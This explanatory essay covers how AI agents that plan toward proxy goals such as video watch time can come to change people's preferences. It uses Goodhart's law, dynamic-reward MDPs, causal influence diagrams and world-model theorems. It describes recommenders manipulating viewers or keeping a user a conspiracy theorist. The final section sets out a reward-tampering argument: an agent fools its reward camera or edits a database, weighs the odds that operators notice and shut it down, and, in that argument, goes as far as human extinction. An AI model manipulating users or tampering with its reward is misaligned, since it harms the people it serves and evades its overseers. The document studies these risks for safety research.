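# How AI agents that plan for a proxy goal can come to change human preferences

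## Proxies, planning agents and the people in their environment

An AI agent that plans towards a measurable target can end up changing the people whose behaviour is measured. AI safety researchers worry about this because it can happen without malice or a bug. The designers pick a number that usually goes up when people get what they want. The agent predicts which actions will raise that number, and some of those actions raise it by changing the people.

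A video service might choose today's recommendations to maximise the time each viewer spends watching over the coming year. The company would presumably like its viewers to be glad of what they watched, but it can measure watch time much more easily than gladness. Watch time is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of what people actually want. The company may have a good reason for planning over a year. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) noted that large platforms seemed to be considering long-term metrics, originally in part to reduce clickbait, which attracts clicks but later annoys viewers. They also describe how a system can increase watch time by steering a viewer into a very long series, which she keeps watching after losing interest because she has already put so many hours into it.

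### When the measure stops tracking the goal

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimises it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975 about statistical regularities that collapse when policymakers use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms. In the paper's set-up, a "regulator" cares about a goal G but can act only on a proxy M. Each possible state of the world has a numerical value for G and for M, and the regulator favours states where M is high. For the video service, M is minutes watched and G is how much a year of watching benefits the viewer.

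Regressional Goodhart is the mildest of the four, and it affects every inexact proxy. In the simplest model, M equals G plus random noise, so a state with a very high M probably has both a high G and some lucky noise. For example, a viewer's longest evening may be due partly to a splendid documentary and partly to her falling asleep with autoplay on. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance, the expected value of G for a given M is exactly half of M. The company therefore overestimates how well it is doing, though choosing a state with a high M is still better than choosing at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) confirms that normal noise produces only this weak effect. If the noise instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the distribution of G, M and G are negatively correlated among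 the top values of M, and harder optimisation does damage.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the world into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose the company's surveys found that satisfaction rises with minutes watched, among people who watch between half an hour and two hours a day. That finding is poor evidence about people who watch eight hours a day. The relationship may have been a rough approximation all along, or it may change past some threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate such a threshold with a gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design tolerance.

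So far the regulator has only selected among states. In causal Goodhart, it intervenes, and its action breaks the link between M and G. In the subtype that Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, the regulator sets M and leaves everything else alone, like a teacher who changes her pupils' grades to higher ones without improving their learning. This requires no misunderstanding, since the teacher may know perfectly well how learning and grades relate.

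Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. Uploaders who learn that the service rewards minutes will stretch a four-minute recipe to fourteen minutes. The traditional example, which may be apocryphal, is from colonial India, where the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

Suppose the recommender raises watch time by making the viewer more compulsive. This is mainly causal Goodhart, because the intervention raises watch time without benefiting her, just as the grades went up without any learning. One way to check is to imagine that the company only searched its records for heavy viewers. It would find some who love the videos and some who cannot stop, but the search would not change anyone. The problem appears when the system acts to produce heavy viewers.

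If we treat the recommender as a separate agent to which the company has given M as an incentive, Manheim and Garrabrant class the case as adversarial Goodhart, specifically a "normal cobra effect". In this effect, the agent finds and changes an additional cause of the metric, one the regulator had not observed or had assumed was constant. A viewer's tastes fit that description well. Manheim and Garrabrant add that this is itself a form of causal Goodhart, through metric manipulation, so the mechanism is the same under either label. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "adversarial" differently, for any system that actively manipulates its proxy. In its milder causal example, a learned scorer favours long answers because length happened to go with quality.

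### States, actions, rewards and horizons

The standard mathematics for such an agent is reinforcement learning, a class of methods for making sequences of decisions (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). The agent acts, the environment responds, and the agent acts again. The usual simplification is the Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

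The state, s, holds whatever matters for what comes next. In the video case that includes the viewer's history and also, whether or not the engineers think about it, her current tastes and mood. The action, a, is today's row of recommendations, and the reward, R, is the number of minutes she watches today. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions in states. The horizon, H, is the number of future steps whose rewards count, here 365. The agent's task is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards from the starting state:

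V_π(s₀) = E_π [ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}) ]

A myopic agent has a horizon of one step, so it compares rows of thumbnails only by how many minutes the viewer will watch tonight. With a horizon of a year, the best action can be one that reduces viewing tonight but increases it by more later. The extra minutes might come from learning what the viewer likes or from changing what she likes, and both count equally toward the total. Carroll and colleagues observe that no recommender can get a user addicted in a single step, but a capable one optimising over many steps could shift a person gradually.

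A textbook Markov decision process also assumes that the designer has supplied the right rewards. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) drop that assumption in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, the number the agent receives. Here the observed reward is minutes, and nobody has written down the intended reward.

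The people an agent affects are part of its environment. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make this explicit in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by giving the person a variable, θ, for everything that affects how she evaluates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Their transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the person's next θ, given the current state, her current θ and the agent's action. An ordinary recommender has no θ in its code, but they argue that one which maximises cumulative engagement must still implicitly model how its users' preferences change, because those changes are part of how its environment behaves.

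### Trial and error, or planning through a model

An agent can look for a good policy in two broad ways. A model-free agent learns which actions lead to high reward in which states from interaction alone, "without the help of an extra model of the environment" (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). A model-free recommender would try varied recommendations on many viewers and gradually favour those that tended to come before high totals. It doesn't need any component that predicts what a viewer will be like next month.

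A model-based agent does contain such a thing. The central idea, in the account of *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), is to learn an approximate model of the environment's dynamics from data and then to plan with it. The core of the model is a transition function: put in a state and an action, and out comes a prediction of the next state. (Definitions differ at the edges. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) keeps the name for methods that also learn a general value function or policy, which would exclude a system that only plans.)

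Planning works through simulated rollouts. The computation starts from the viewer's record as it stands this morning. A candidate policy proposes a row of videos. The learned model predicts how long she will watch and what her state will be tomorrow, that predicted tomorrow goes back in as the new starting point, and the loop runs until 365 imaginary days have passed. The planner adds up the predicted minutes, repeats the exercise for other candidates, and keeps the one with the highest total. It can then carry out only the first day of the plan and start afresh the next morning. No viewer has watched anything in the meantime. *Bootstrapped model learning and error correction for planning with uncertainty* (2020) writes the probability of one such rollout, τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T), as a product:

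p(τ) = p(s₁) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The factor π comes from the policy and the last factor from the learned model, so the quality of the plan depends on how accurately the model represents the viewer. Small errors can compound over a simulated year. One precaution in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* is to draw several plausible models from the data and consider the expected return under each, so that a plan does not depend on one model's mistake. This does not guard against a plan that relies on a correct prediction, because if viewers really do become hooked, all the models will predict it.

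A model-free system can also learn to influence people, but it must first influence real viewers by chance and receive a reward, which reinforces the behaviour. A planner whose model generalises well could combine short sequences of recommendations that many viewers have been through into a longer one that no viewer has. Developers now also build world models into agents based on language models, as *Agentic Large Language Models* reports, so the technique is not limited to recommenders.

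### Preferences, beliefs and feedback

"Changing the viewer" can mean changing her preferences or her beliefs, among other things. Her preferences are what she wants. After six months of true crime, she may prefer it to the gardening programmes she used to love. Her beliefs are what she takes to be true. A run of alarming clips might convince her that her city has become dangerous, so that she watches every update even though she cares about safety no more than before. The clips can do this without a single false statement, just as someone can keep a friend off a plane with accurate reports of recent crashes, an example from Carroll and colleagues.

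Feedback is what the person does that the system records, such as minutes, likes or ratings, and it is the only one of the three that the service observes. It can move while the other two stay put, for instance when the next episode starts before she has found the remote. It can also move because of them. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, describe a person who gives a good rating to a credible-sounding summary that misses the key points. The rater wants the same thing as ever, a good summary, and wrongly believes that she has one. In the same post a recommender makes a user more emotional and so collects more likes. (Where an agent gains by improperly influencing the process that produces its reward, the literature speaks of reward tampering.)

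An AI system may not represent a person's preferences separately from her beliefs. Carroll and colleagues point out that its planning might then not be recognisable as planning to influence anyone's mind, even when it has that effect.

### Influence and manipulation

Influence is the neutral word for a change in a person's preferences, beliefs or feedback relative to what would have happened without the system. This definition requires choosing a baseline, which could be random recommendations, a chronological list, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. People's tastes change under every one of these.

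Manipulation is an illegitimate kind of influence, and it has no agreed definition. Carroll and colleagues sort the existing proposed definitions by four criteria: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. A system with this incentive may still not manipulate anyone, because with little data or poor training it may never find the behaviour that raises its reward. Manipulation is also possible without the incentive, since a randomly initialised system could, with extremely low probability, behave in a maximally manipulative way.

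Intent distinguishes an agent that plans to change people's preferences from one that changes them by accident. Under one definition, which makes no claim about minds, a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. In a formal version by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the agent must have performed the action and had alternatives, and the action must have scored at least as high as any alternative under the agent's own world model and utility function. Applying this test requires access to that world model. An engineer can at least try to inspect the rollouts of an explicit planner, but in a model-free agent or a language model, any world model is implicit in the network.

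Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. On the view that manipulation must be covert, someone who knows about the influence and assents to it has been persuaded, and someone who knows and does not assent has been coerced. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that guilt trips are a classic form of manipulation and can be open. The post by Ward and colleagues counts appeals to a user's biases and emotions among the covert means. A reader commented that any content could appeal to someone's biases, so a recommender cannot separate covert content from the rest without relying on subjective judgement or arbitrary social norms.

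The reader seems right that a clip is not covert in itself. The complaint has less force if covertness depends on what the viewer knows, but then somebody has to decide what she must know (that a recommender is running, how it ranks videos, or how the company trained it) and how to find out whether she knows it. Asking her is unreliable, because people misjudge how such systems work and tend to agree when someone suggests that the system changed them.

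Harm is the criterion that most people care about, and the hardest to define without taking sides. One proposal counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off on balance without it, which again requires a baseline, as well as a view of what "better off" means. Enrolling people as organ donors unless they opt out greatly increases registrations, but it works through inertia and arguably bypasses deliberation. Some researchers avoid the question by classifying all intentional influence as manipulation, which is too broad because it includes a program that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn faster. Such a program has an incentive, by design, to change what pupils believe, and would be useless if it didn't change it.

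### How to read a causal influence diagram

Of the four criteria, incentives have the most developed formal tool, the causal influence diagram, which represents a decision problem as a graph. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the utility or reward it maximises, and circles for all other variables (called chance nodes in some papers and structure nodes in others). An arrow into a circle or a diamond means that one variable may causally affect another. An arrow into a square, usually dotted, means that the agent knows the value of the variable the arrow comes from when it decides.

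*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes an example similar to the video service. A recommender chooses posts to maximise clicks, using a model of the user's original opinions that is derived from those opinions. The posts and the original opinions both affect the user's later, influenced opinions. Clicks depend on the posts and the influenced opinions.

| Variable | Node | On a directed path from decision to reward? |
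|---|---|---|
| Posts to show | Square | Yes, as its start |
| User's original opinions | Circle | No: the posts come too late to affect them |
| Model of original opinions | Circle | No, for the same reason |
| User's influenced opinions | Circle | Yes: posts → opinions → clicks |
| Clicks | Diamond | Yes, as its end |

An instrumental goal is something worth bringing about because it leads to reward. Everitt and colleagues require that the agent can cause the event and that the event increases the observed reward. In the diagram, a variable can therefore be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a directed path, one that follows the arrows, from a decision to a reward. The recommender might get more clicks if it could rewrite the user's original opinions, but no arrow leads to them from the decision. The influenced opinions do lie on a path from the decision to the reward, so changing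 them may be useful.

A second rule covers variables that affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions. Suppose the video service asks each viewer what she would like to see, and her answer affects only tomorrow's recommendations. The agent may then have reason to make the answer more informative, but it has no other reason to influence it.

A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that one exists, because a missing path proves that one variable cannot affect another, while a path shows only that it could. A user whose opinions no post can shift has the same diagram as a user who believes whatever she saw last. *Agent Incentives* proves that when a diagram has such a path, some set of numbers behind the arrows would create the incentive, but the actual numbers may not. The diagram also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and it will be wrong wherever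 its author was mistaken about what causes what. Whether changing the viewer beats leaving her alone depends on how far her tastes move, how many minutes are lost at the start in changing them, and how many of the 365 days remain in which to collect the gain.

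## How a plan comes to include changing a person

Suppose the viewer from the video service watches gardening programmes for 40 minutes a day, and would do so all year if the service kept showing them. Suppose also that sixty days of true crime would change her tastes. She would watch only 30 minutes a day during that time, because she would not like it much at first, and 50 minutes a day from then on. Over the year, she would watch 14,600 minutes if shown gardening and 17,050 if shown true crime. A planner that maximises minutes watched over the year will choose true crime.

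These numbers are made up, but a service could arrive at similar real ones through ordinary engineering. The process starts with logs of what the service showed each viewer and what she did next. Some viewers' tastes changed while the service was recording. Nobody has to label these changes. They appear in the logs as histories in which a viewer clicks a thumbnail in June that she did not click in January.

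Engineers then train a model to predict the logs. A model that treated tastes as fixed would predict June badly, so training favours one that captures how people's tastes change and how that change depends on what they have been watching. Carroll and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper on changing reward functions that one could learn how people's evaluations change from a large and varied set of histories, provided that people in the same state of mind tend to change in the same way. If they do, other gardeners' histories are evidence of how the viewer would change, even if she has not changed yet.

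Next, the planner simulates the year under various policies and adds up the predicted minutes. It compares 14,600 with 17,050 and chooses the policy with the larger total, although the extra minutes come from changing her.

No engineer had to intend to manipulate her or build that intent into the planner. The engineers wanted accurate predictions and a high watch time, and they got both. The finished planner might still meet a functional definition of intent, such as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, because it had alternatives and scored this plan highest.

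In the future that scores highest, the person has often become easier to satisfy, meaning only that she gives higher scores. Carroll and colleagues describe a case in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, where a robot and a person make soup together. In their variant, the person enjoys some tasks more than others, and doing a task makes her like it more. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so someone who loves carrying onions gets to do her favourite task three times per soup, while someone who loves carrying plates does hers once. If the person starts out loving plates, a robot that maximises both her enjoyment and the game score has a reason to stand in front of the plates until she gives up and fetches onions. This is a thought experiment, and nobody trained such a robot for it. The robot wouldn't have to lie to her, and the only psychology its plan relies on is that people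 come to like what they do.

### A reward function for every state of mind

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. To describe people who change, Carroll and colleagues define a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, which has one for each cognitive state the person could be in:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, {R_θ}⟩

S, A and Θ are the sets of world states, actions and cognitive states, and T is the joint transition function for the world state and the person's cognitive state θ. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give the system for taking action a in state s and bringing about state s′.

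This notation lets a person in one cognitive state judge a step that happens while she is in another. The gardening viewer can judge today a service that will recommend murder shows to her next June, and her judgment may differ from the one she will make in June. If θ were instead part of the state in an ordinary Markov decision process with a single reward function, the June step would get only one score, most naturally the June viewer's, and the calculation would leave out her present objection.

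The paper defines a person's reward function, R_θ, practically, as whatever the best available reward-learning technique would produce if applied to her in her current cognitive state. Such techniques pick up tiredness, false beliefs and passing moods along with anything deeper, so R_θ can change without a change in her values. Ideally, according to the paper, a loss of interest in breakfast after eating it would not count as a change, but such factors probably can't be cleanly separated from preferences in general.

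A DR-MDP does not settle which θ should judge which step. For that the designer has to choose a utility function, U(ξ), which scores a whole trajectory ξ. A service that counts minutes as viewers watch them has in effect already chosen. Each day's score comes from the person as she is that day, and the system maximises what the authors call real-time reward:

U_RT(ξ) = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_{H−1}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

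Other choices are possible, though they have problems too. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use this one, because they are rewarded for engagement, which comes from the user as they are at the time.

### Influence, compared with doing nothing

As its baseline for measuring influence, the DR-MDP paper uses an inaction policy, π_noop, which takes a "do nothing" action at every step. The person's possible sequences of cognitive states, ξ^θ = (θ₀, …, θ_{H−1}), have some probability distribution under inaction, which the authors call the natural reward evolution. A policy π influences the person if it produces a different distribution:

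P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how a person's preferences would naturally evolve. If even one optimal policy doesn't, there is no incentive in this sense, though an agent that breaks ties at random could still pick a policy that does.

A system can therefore influence someone by keeping her preferences the same. If the viewer would have tired of true crime on her own but the service keeps her interested, it has influenced her, even though a chart of her tastes over time would be flat.

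The definition also covers side effects. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards an agent only for acting as randomly as possible. The best policy picks recommendations at random, and random recommendations may well change people compared with no recommendations. By their definition, this objective creates an incentive for influence, even though the agent gains nothing from the change. The narrower definition used with causal influence diagrams would not count this as an incentive, because it requires that the agent be able to do better by controlling the variable. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because the person changes either way. A drawback is that "incentive" then loses some of its usual meaning, and the definition does not distinguish the true-crime plan, which works because the viewer changes, from a plan that changes her by accident.

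It is also unclear what counts as doing nothing for a recommender, which always has to show something. One of the paper's examples uses ordinary news as the stand-in for inaction, which the paper acknowledges is somewhat arbitrary. The inequality also has no threshold, so by this definition a weather app that slightly worsens people's moods influences them, and someone still has to decide which influence matters.

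### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a user called Bob can be in one of two cognitive states, natural or influenced. At each step the system either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob gives −100 to every step in which the system shows him conspiracy theories, and in his influenced state he gives +100.

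Bob starts out natural, so he scores the first influencing step at −100. By the second step he is a conspiracy theorist and scores it at +100, as he does each one after that. Constant influence over a horizon of H steps therefore totals

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

The total for doing nothing depends on how natural Bob scores an uneventful step. In an example about a personal trainer, which the authors describe as mathematically identical, the score is +10. The optimal policies that they list for Bob at a horizon of two fit a score of 0 better. The comparison comes out the same way from H = 3 onwards:

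| Horizon H | Constant influence | Doing nothing, at 0 a step | Doing nothing, at +10 a step | Which is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 | 10 | Doing nothing |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 | A tie at 0 a step; doing nothing at +10 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 30 | Influence |
| 10 | 800 | 0 | 100 | Influence |

Stopping and starting would not help the system, because Bob recovers during each pause and converting him again costs another 100.

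If natural Bob judged all ten influencing steps, including the ones in which he is a conspiracy theorist, he would give them −1,000 in total, while influenced Bob would give them +1,000. The planner gets 800, which neither Bob would give, because its own action changes Bob, so natural Bob judges only the first step and influenced Bob judges the rest.

One might object that if natural Bob really hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first step at minus several thousand, to cover all the time he will spend as one. Carroll and colleagues answer that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and the two would keep escalating forever. A more practical difficulty is that a recommender records that Bob skipped a video or closed the app, and these signals are not scaled by the number of years at stake.

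The authors chose the numbers as values that reward learning might plausibly produce, so the example shows only that such a case can exist. We also can't tell much from the arithmetic about whether the influence is bad. In the personal trainer example, Diana is lying on the couch, tired. A nudge to exercise scores −100 while she is tired and +100 once she has energy. The planner nudges her for the same reason that it converts Bob, and many people would be glad that it did.

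In another of the paper's examples, the person prefers to be left alone, by the same margin, both before and after the system changes her. The original version of her gives a reward of 5 to a step in which the system leaves her alone and 0 to one in which it influences her. The changed version gives 25 and 20. Leaving her alone for all ten steps earns 50. A planner that maximises real-time reward influences her for nine steps and leaves her alone for the last, which earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. This plan earns more because the changed person gives higher rewards to both kinds of step, including the influence she doesn't want.

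### Opportunity cost and long horizons

While a system is changing someone's preferences, it usually gets less reward than it could by serving the preferences she already has. Economists call this forgone gain an opportunity cost. For the gardening viewer, it is 10 minutes of viewing a day for 60 days, or 600 minutes. Afterwards she watches 10 minutes a day more than she originally did, so the plan breaks even on day 120. A planner with a 90-day horizon would leave her tastes alone, because showing her gardening videos yields 3,600 minutes in that time and changing her tastes yields 3,300.

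Carroll and colleagues prove that in one class of cases a long enough horizon always outweighs this cost. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the DR-MDP is finite and deterministic and that the person has two possible cognitive states, an original one, θ_o, and a changed one, θ_c. The system can reach a point at which some action moves her from θ_o to θ_c, and she can never move back. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step, in the long run, when the system follows policy π from state s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the starting state, s′ the state just after the influencing action, and Π_o the set of policies that never change her. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive ε,

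r̄(π, s′, θ_c) − max over π_o in Π_o of r̄(π_o, s₀, θ_o) > ε

If a changed person can yield more real-time reward per step in the long run than the original person could at best, then every policy that is optimal for that reward influences the person once the planning horizon H is large enough.

The system takes a fixed number of steps to reach the influencing action, and its total loss over those steps is also fixed. The proof relies on this loss occurring only once. Averaged over h steps, the loss approaches zero as h grows, while the average advantage of having changed the person eventually exceeds ε.

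The theorem does not specify how long the planning horizon must be, and it could be longer than any company would plan for. The theorem also doesn't cover Bob's case, because he recovers when the system stops, though the planner reaches the same result by never stopping. Nor does it apply where the benefit of influence fades. In an example from the paper, leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step, while influencing her gives −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on down. Influence is optimal for horizons from 6 to 15 steps, but not for longer ones. If the appeal of true crime fades after a year or two, a planner with a correct model and a ten-year horizon might stick with gardening.

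### What a learned model adds

The arithmetic so far applies to any system that finds the best policy, by whatever method. A planner with a learned model can discover in simulation that influencing a viewer helps it achieve its proxy goal. The plan for sixty days of true crime is then complete before the first viewer receives it, so an engineer who searched the logs beforehand for signs that the service was pushing people towards true crime might have found none.

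The planner can use the same model for other goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that an accurate world model is enough to work out good policies for any well-defined objective, without further interaction with the environment. If the company switches its target from minutes to purchases, the planner can use what it has already learned about how viewers change to work out which changes lead them to buy more.

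Learned models make mistakes, though, and planning tends to select for them. The planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted total, and that total can be high because the plan is good or because the model overestimates it. This is regressional Goodhart inside the simulator, with the prediction as the proxy and the real outcome as the goal. Suppose 1,000 candidate plans would all really produce 14,600 minutes, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 500 minutes. The prediction for the top-ranked plan will on average be about 1,600 minutes too high, and searching through more plans makes the gap wider. The errors are also likely to be larger for plans that put viewers into states which few people in the logs have been in, such as a plan to change someone's tastes drastically.

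The service's model can mistake correlation for causation. Suppose the logs show that fans of true crime watch for longer. The genre may have made them watch more, or people with free evenings may be drawn to it. Richens and Everitt (2024) note in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the direction of causation between two variables cannot in general be recovered from their joint distribution without further assumptions. The service could learn the difference by sometimes recommending shows at random. If it doesn't, its model may predict that true crime will make anyone watch for longer.

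The planner might show the gardening viewer the sixty days of murder programmes because it wrongly predicts that she will end up watching for 50 minutes. If she instead becomes anxious, sleeps badly and watches for 35, the company loses viewing time. A planner that makes a new plan every morning will soon drop this one, but the viewer will still be anxious. Planning with several plausible models gives some protection, since their predictions of her reaction may differ. A model can also miss a real effect on people. The planner will then rate two plans as equal even though only one changes the viewer, and it may pick that one without predicting the change.

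### Agents without an explicit planner

Many agents, such as model-free recommenders, have no separate simulator. Two results from researchers at Google DeepMind suggest that such agents, if sufficiently capable, still learn something about how people change and so could act on it.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term "world model" for anything from predictive models of dynamics to video generators and learned simulators. The 2025 theorem uses the term narrowly, to mean an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

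Richens and Everitt consider agents that keep performing well when their environment shifts. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had an unfamiliar treatment. She cannot experiment on them, so she can keep making good decisions only if she knows how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. Their theorem covers any agent whose expected utility stays within δ of the best possible under every shift in a large set, where a shift is an intervention on the environment's variables. For almost all such decision problems, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices alone. The model's error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and is zero when δ is zero.

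The proof assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, as when a system classifies an image, so it does not cover a recommender that changes its viewers. The paper says the result should carry over to agents that do affect their environment, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, but it does not prove this. The proof also requires the agent to be robust to interventions on every variable in the environment, which is a demanding condition for any real system.

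Richens and colleagues deal with agents that act. Their agent accepts goals, such as reaching a certain state, and sequences of goals. The number of sub-goals in a sequence is its depth, n. The agent need not be perfect, but for every goal up to depth n its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate that one can extract from the agent's policy. For n greater than 1, the theorem gives

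|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The extraction works by giving the agent goals that it can meet by bringing about either of two incompatible outcomes. A competent agent will pursue the outcome it is more likely to achieve, and its first move shows which one that is. With enough well-chosen goals of this kind, one can work out the probabilities. In a test of a simplified version, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error of the recovered model fell as the agent became able to reach deeper goals. This happened even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption.

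With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives an error of at most about 0.105 in the estimated probability of an event with an even chance. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the bound is about 0.021, twice the probability. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem and contain no information about a harmful reaction that one viewer in a hundred has. The paper also makes the general point that imperfect agents need not learn rare transitions.

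They also prove that an agent which pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain a world model at all, because they can construct one that acts optimally whatever the transition probabilities are. (Such an agent can still affect people, as clickbait does.)

The 2025 theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to people. It assumes a fully observed environment, but nobody fully observes a viewer's mood. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes permanent changes. Theorem 1 of Carroll and colleagues requires a permanent change, so if the person counts as part of the environment, no single environment satisfies both theorems. Finally, the 2025 theorem concerns agents that can pursue many different goals, which excludes a recommender that only maximises minutes, though an assistant that carries out whatever its users ask is closer to such an agent.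 *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly observed environments and shows that less general agents already contain enough information to compute a model of their environment.

Even where the theorem holds, it establishes only that the agent's policy contains the information. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that it does not show that the agent uses the information to plan. A capable agent without a planner may therefore contain the information needed to work out how to change people, and still never do so. But leaving out the simulator does not guarantee that the agent lacks this information.

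None of these theorems shows how accurately present systems predict people's reactions, which is an empirical question. Richens and colleagues observe that real environments are open, complex and short of data, and that an agent cannot be reliably good at long-range goals where nobody can learn the underlying dynamics. If people are too unpredictable for anyone to model a year ahead, detailed year-long plans for changing a particular person will mostly fail, but cruder plans might still work. To raise watch time across millions of viewers, a system only needs to predict the average reaction slightly better than chance, and it can do so while being wrong about most individual viewers.

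## What the agent learns to treat as its reward

The planner that chose true crime had a fixed definition of its reward, which was minutes watched. An agent that learns about its reward from experience receives a number without a definition and has to work out what the number depends on.

In the video service, each reward results from a chain of events. The viewer enjoys a programme, so she keeps watching. The app counts the playing time, a database stores the total, and the agent receives that total as its reward. Her enjoyment, her watching and the database entry usually rise and fall together, so an agent could conclude from the logs that reward depends on any one of them. Each conclusion leads to a different plan. If reward depends on enjoyment, the agent should find better programmes. If it depends on watching, getting her to watch compulsively would work just as well. If it depends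 on the database entry, an agent with access to the database could ignore her and edit the entry.

An agent rewarded for minutes watched will soon learn from ordinary use that enjoyment isn't its reward, because the minutes keep adding up when viewers fall asleep with autoplay on. It is harder for the agent to learn whether its reward is the watching or the database entry that records it, because the two rarely differ unless somebody interferes.

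### The box, the camera and the piece of paper

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would have a reason to interfere with how it is rewarded. In an article for The Decoder, a technology news site, Cohen and Hutter explain the idea with an imaginary box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The agent sees this number through a camera and chooses its actions to maximise it.

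Let b be the number on the box at some step, c the number that the camera sees, and r the reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with either of two models:

μ_dist: r = b (reward tracks the box)

μ_prox: r = c (reward tracks what the camera sees)

The subscripts stand for "distal" and "proximal", because the box is further from the agent than the camera image is. While nothing comes between the box and the camera, b and c are equal, and both models predict every reward perfectly. By Bayes' rule, the agent's relative confidence in them therefore never moves from where it started, however much data it collects:

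P(μ_prox | data) / P(μ_dist | data) = P(μ_prox) / P(μ_dist)

To test which model is right, the agent can write a 1 on a piece of paper and hold it in front of the camera while the box shows, say, 0.4. The camera sees the 1, so the agent receives a reward of 1. Since μ_dist predicted 0.4, the agent discards that model and from then on tries to maximise the number that the camera sees.

The test could not have supported the hypothesis about the box, because the agent receives its reward through the camera. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about rewards from people. If we send the agent a large reward to show that we like something about the world, it may conclude that we liked the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

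An agent has a reason to run the test if it expects to gain from the answer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that ordinary work earns 0.6 a step and that the agent's horizon is H steps. The test takes one step and at worst earns nothing on it. If μ_prox is right, the agent can leave the paper in place and gain an extra 0.4 on each of the remaining H − 1 steps. If p is the probability that it assigns to μ_prox, the test is worthwhile when

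0.4 × p × (H − 1) > 0.6

With a horizon of 365 steps, p only has to exceed about 0.4%, whereas even p = 1 would not be enough with a horizon of two steps. If the test carries a 1% chance that the operators notice and switch the agent off, and it loses all later reward, the threshold at 365 steps rises to about 2%.

### What the argument assumes

Cohen and colleagues need four assumptions to conclude that the agent will interfere with its reward, and another two to conclude that this would be catastrophic.

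| Assumption | An agent that would break it |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment | One that never models where its reward comes from |
| 2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally | One too cautious to try anything unfamiliar |
| 3. It has no large initial bias against μ_prox | One whose whole experience is of chessboards |
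| 4. A test that separates the models is cheap, according to both of them | One with a very short horizon |
| 5. If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | One sealed in a room with its operator until the task is over |
| 6. An advanced agent can beat a weaker one whenever winning is possible | One no more capable than the people guarding it |

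The last two assumptions extend the argument from cheating to extinction. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter point out that the agent could always do more to keep its camera reading a 1 forever, by guarding it against asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans. This takes energy, which people also need. An agent could interfere with its reward without becoming capable enough for this part of the argument to apply.

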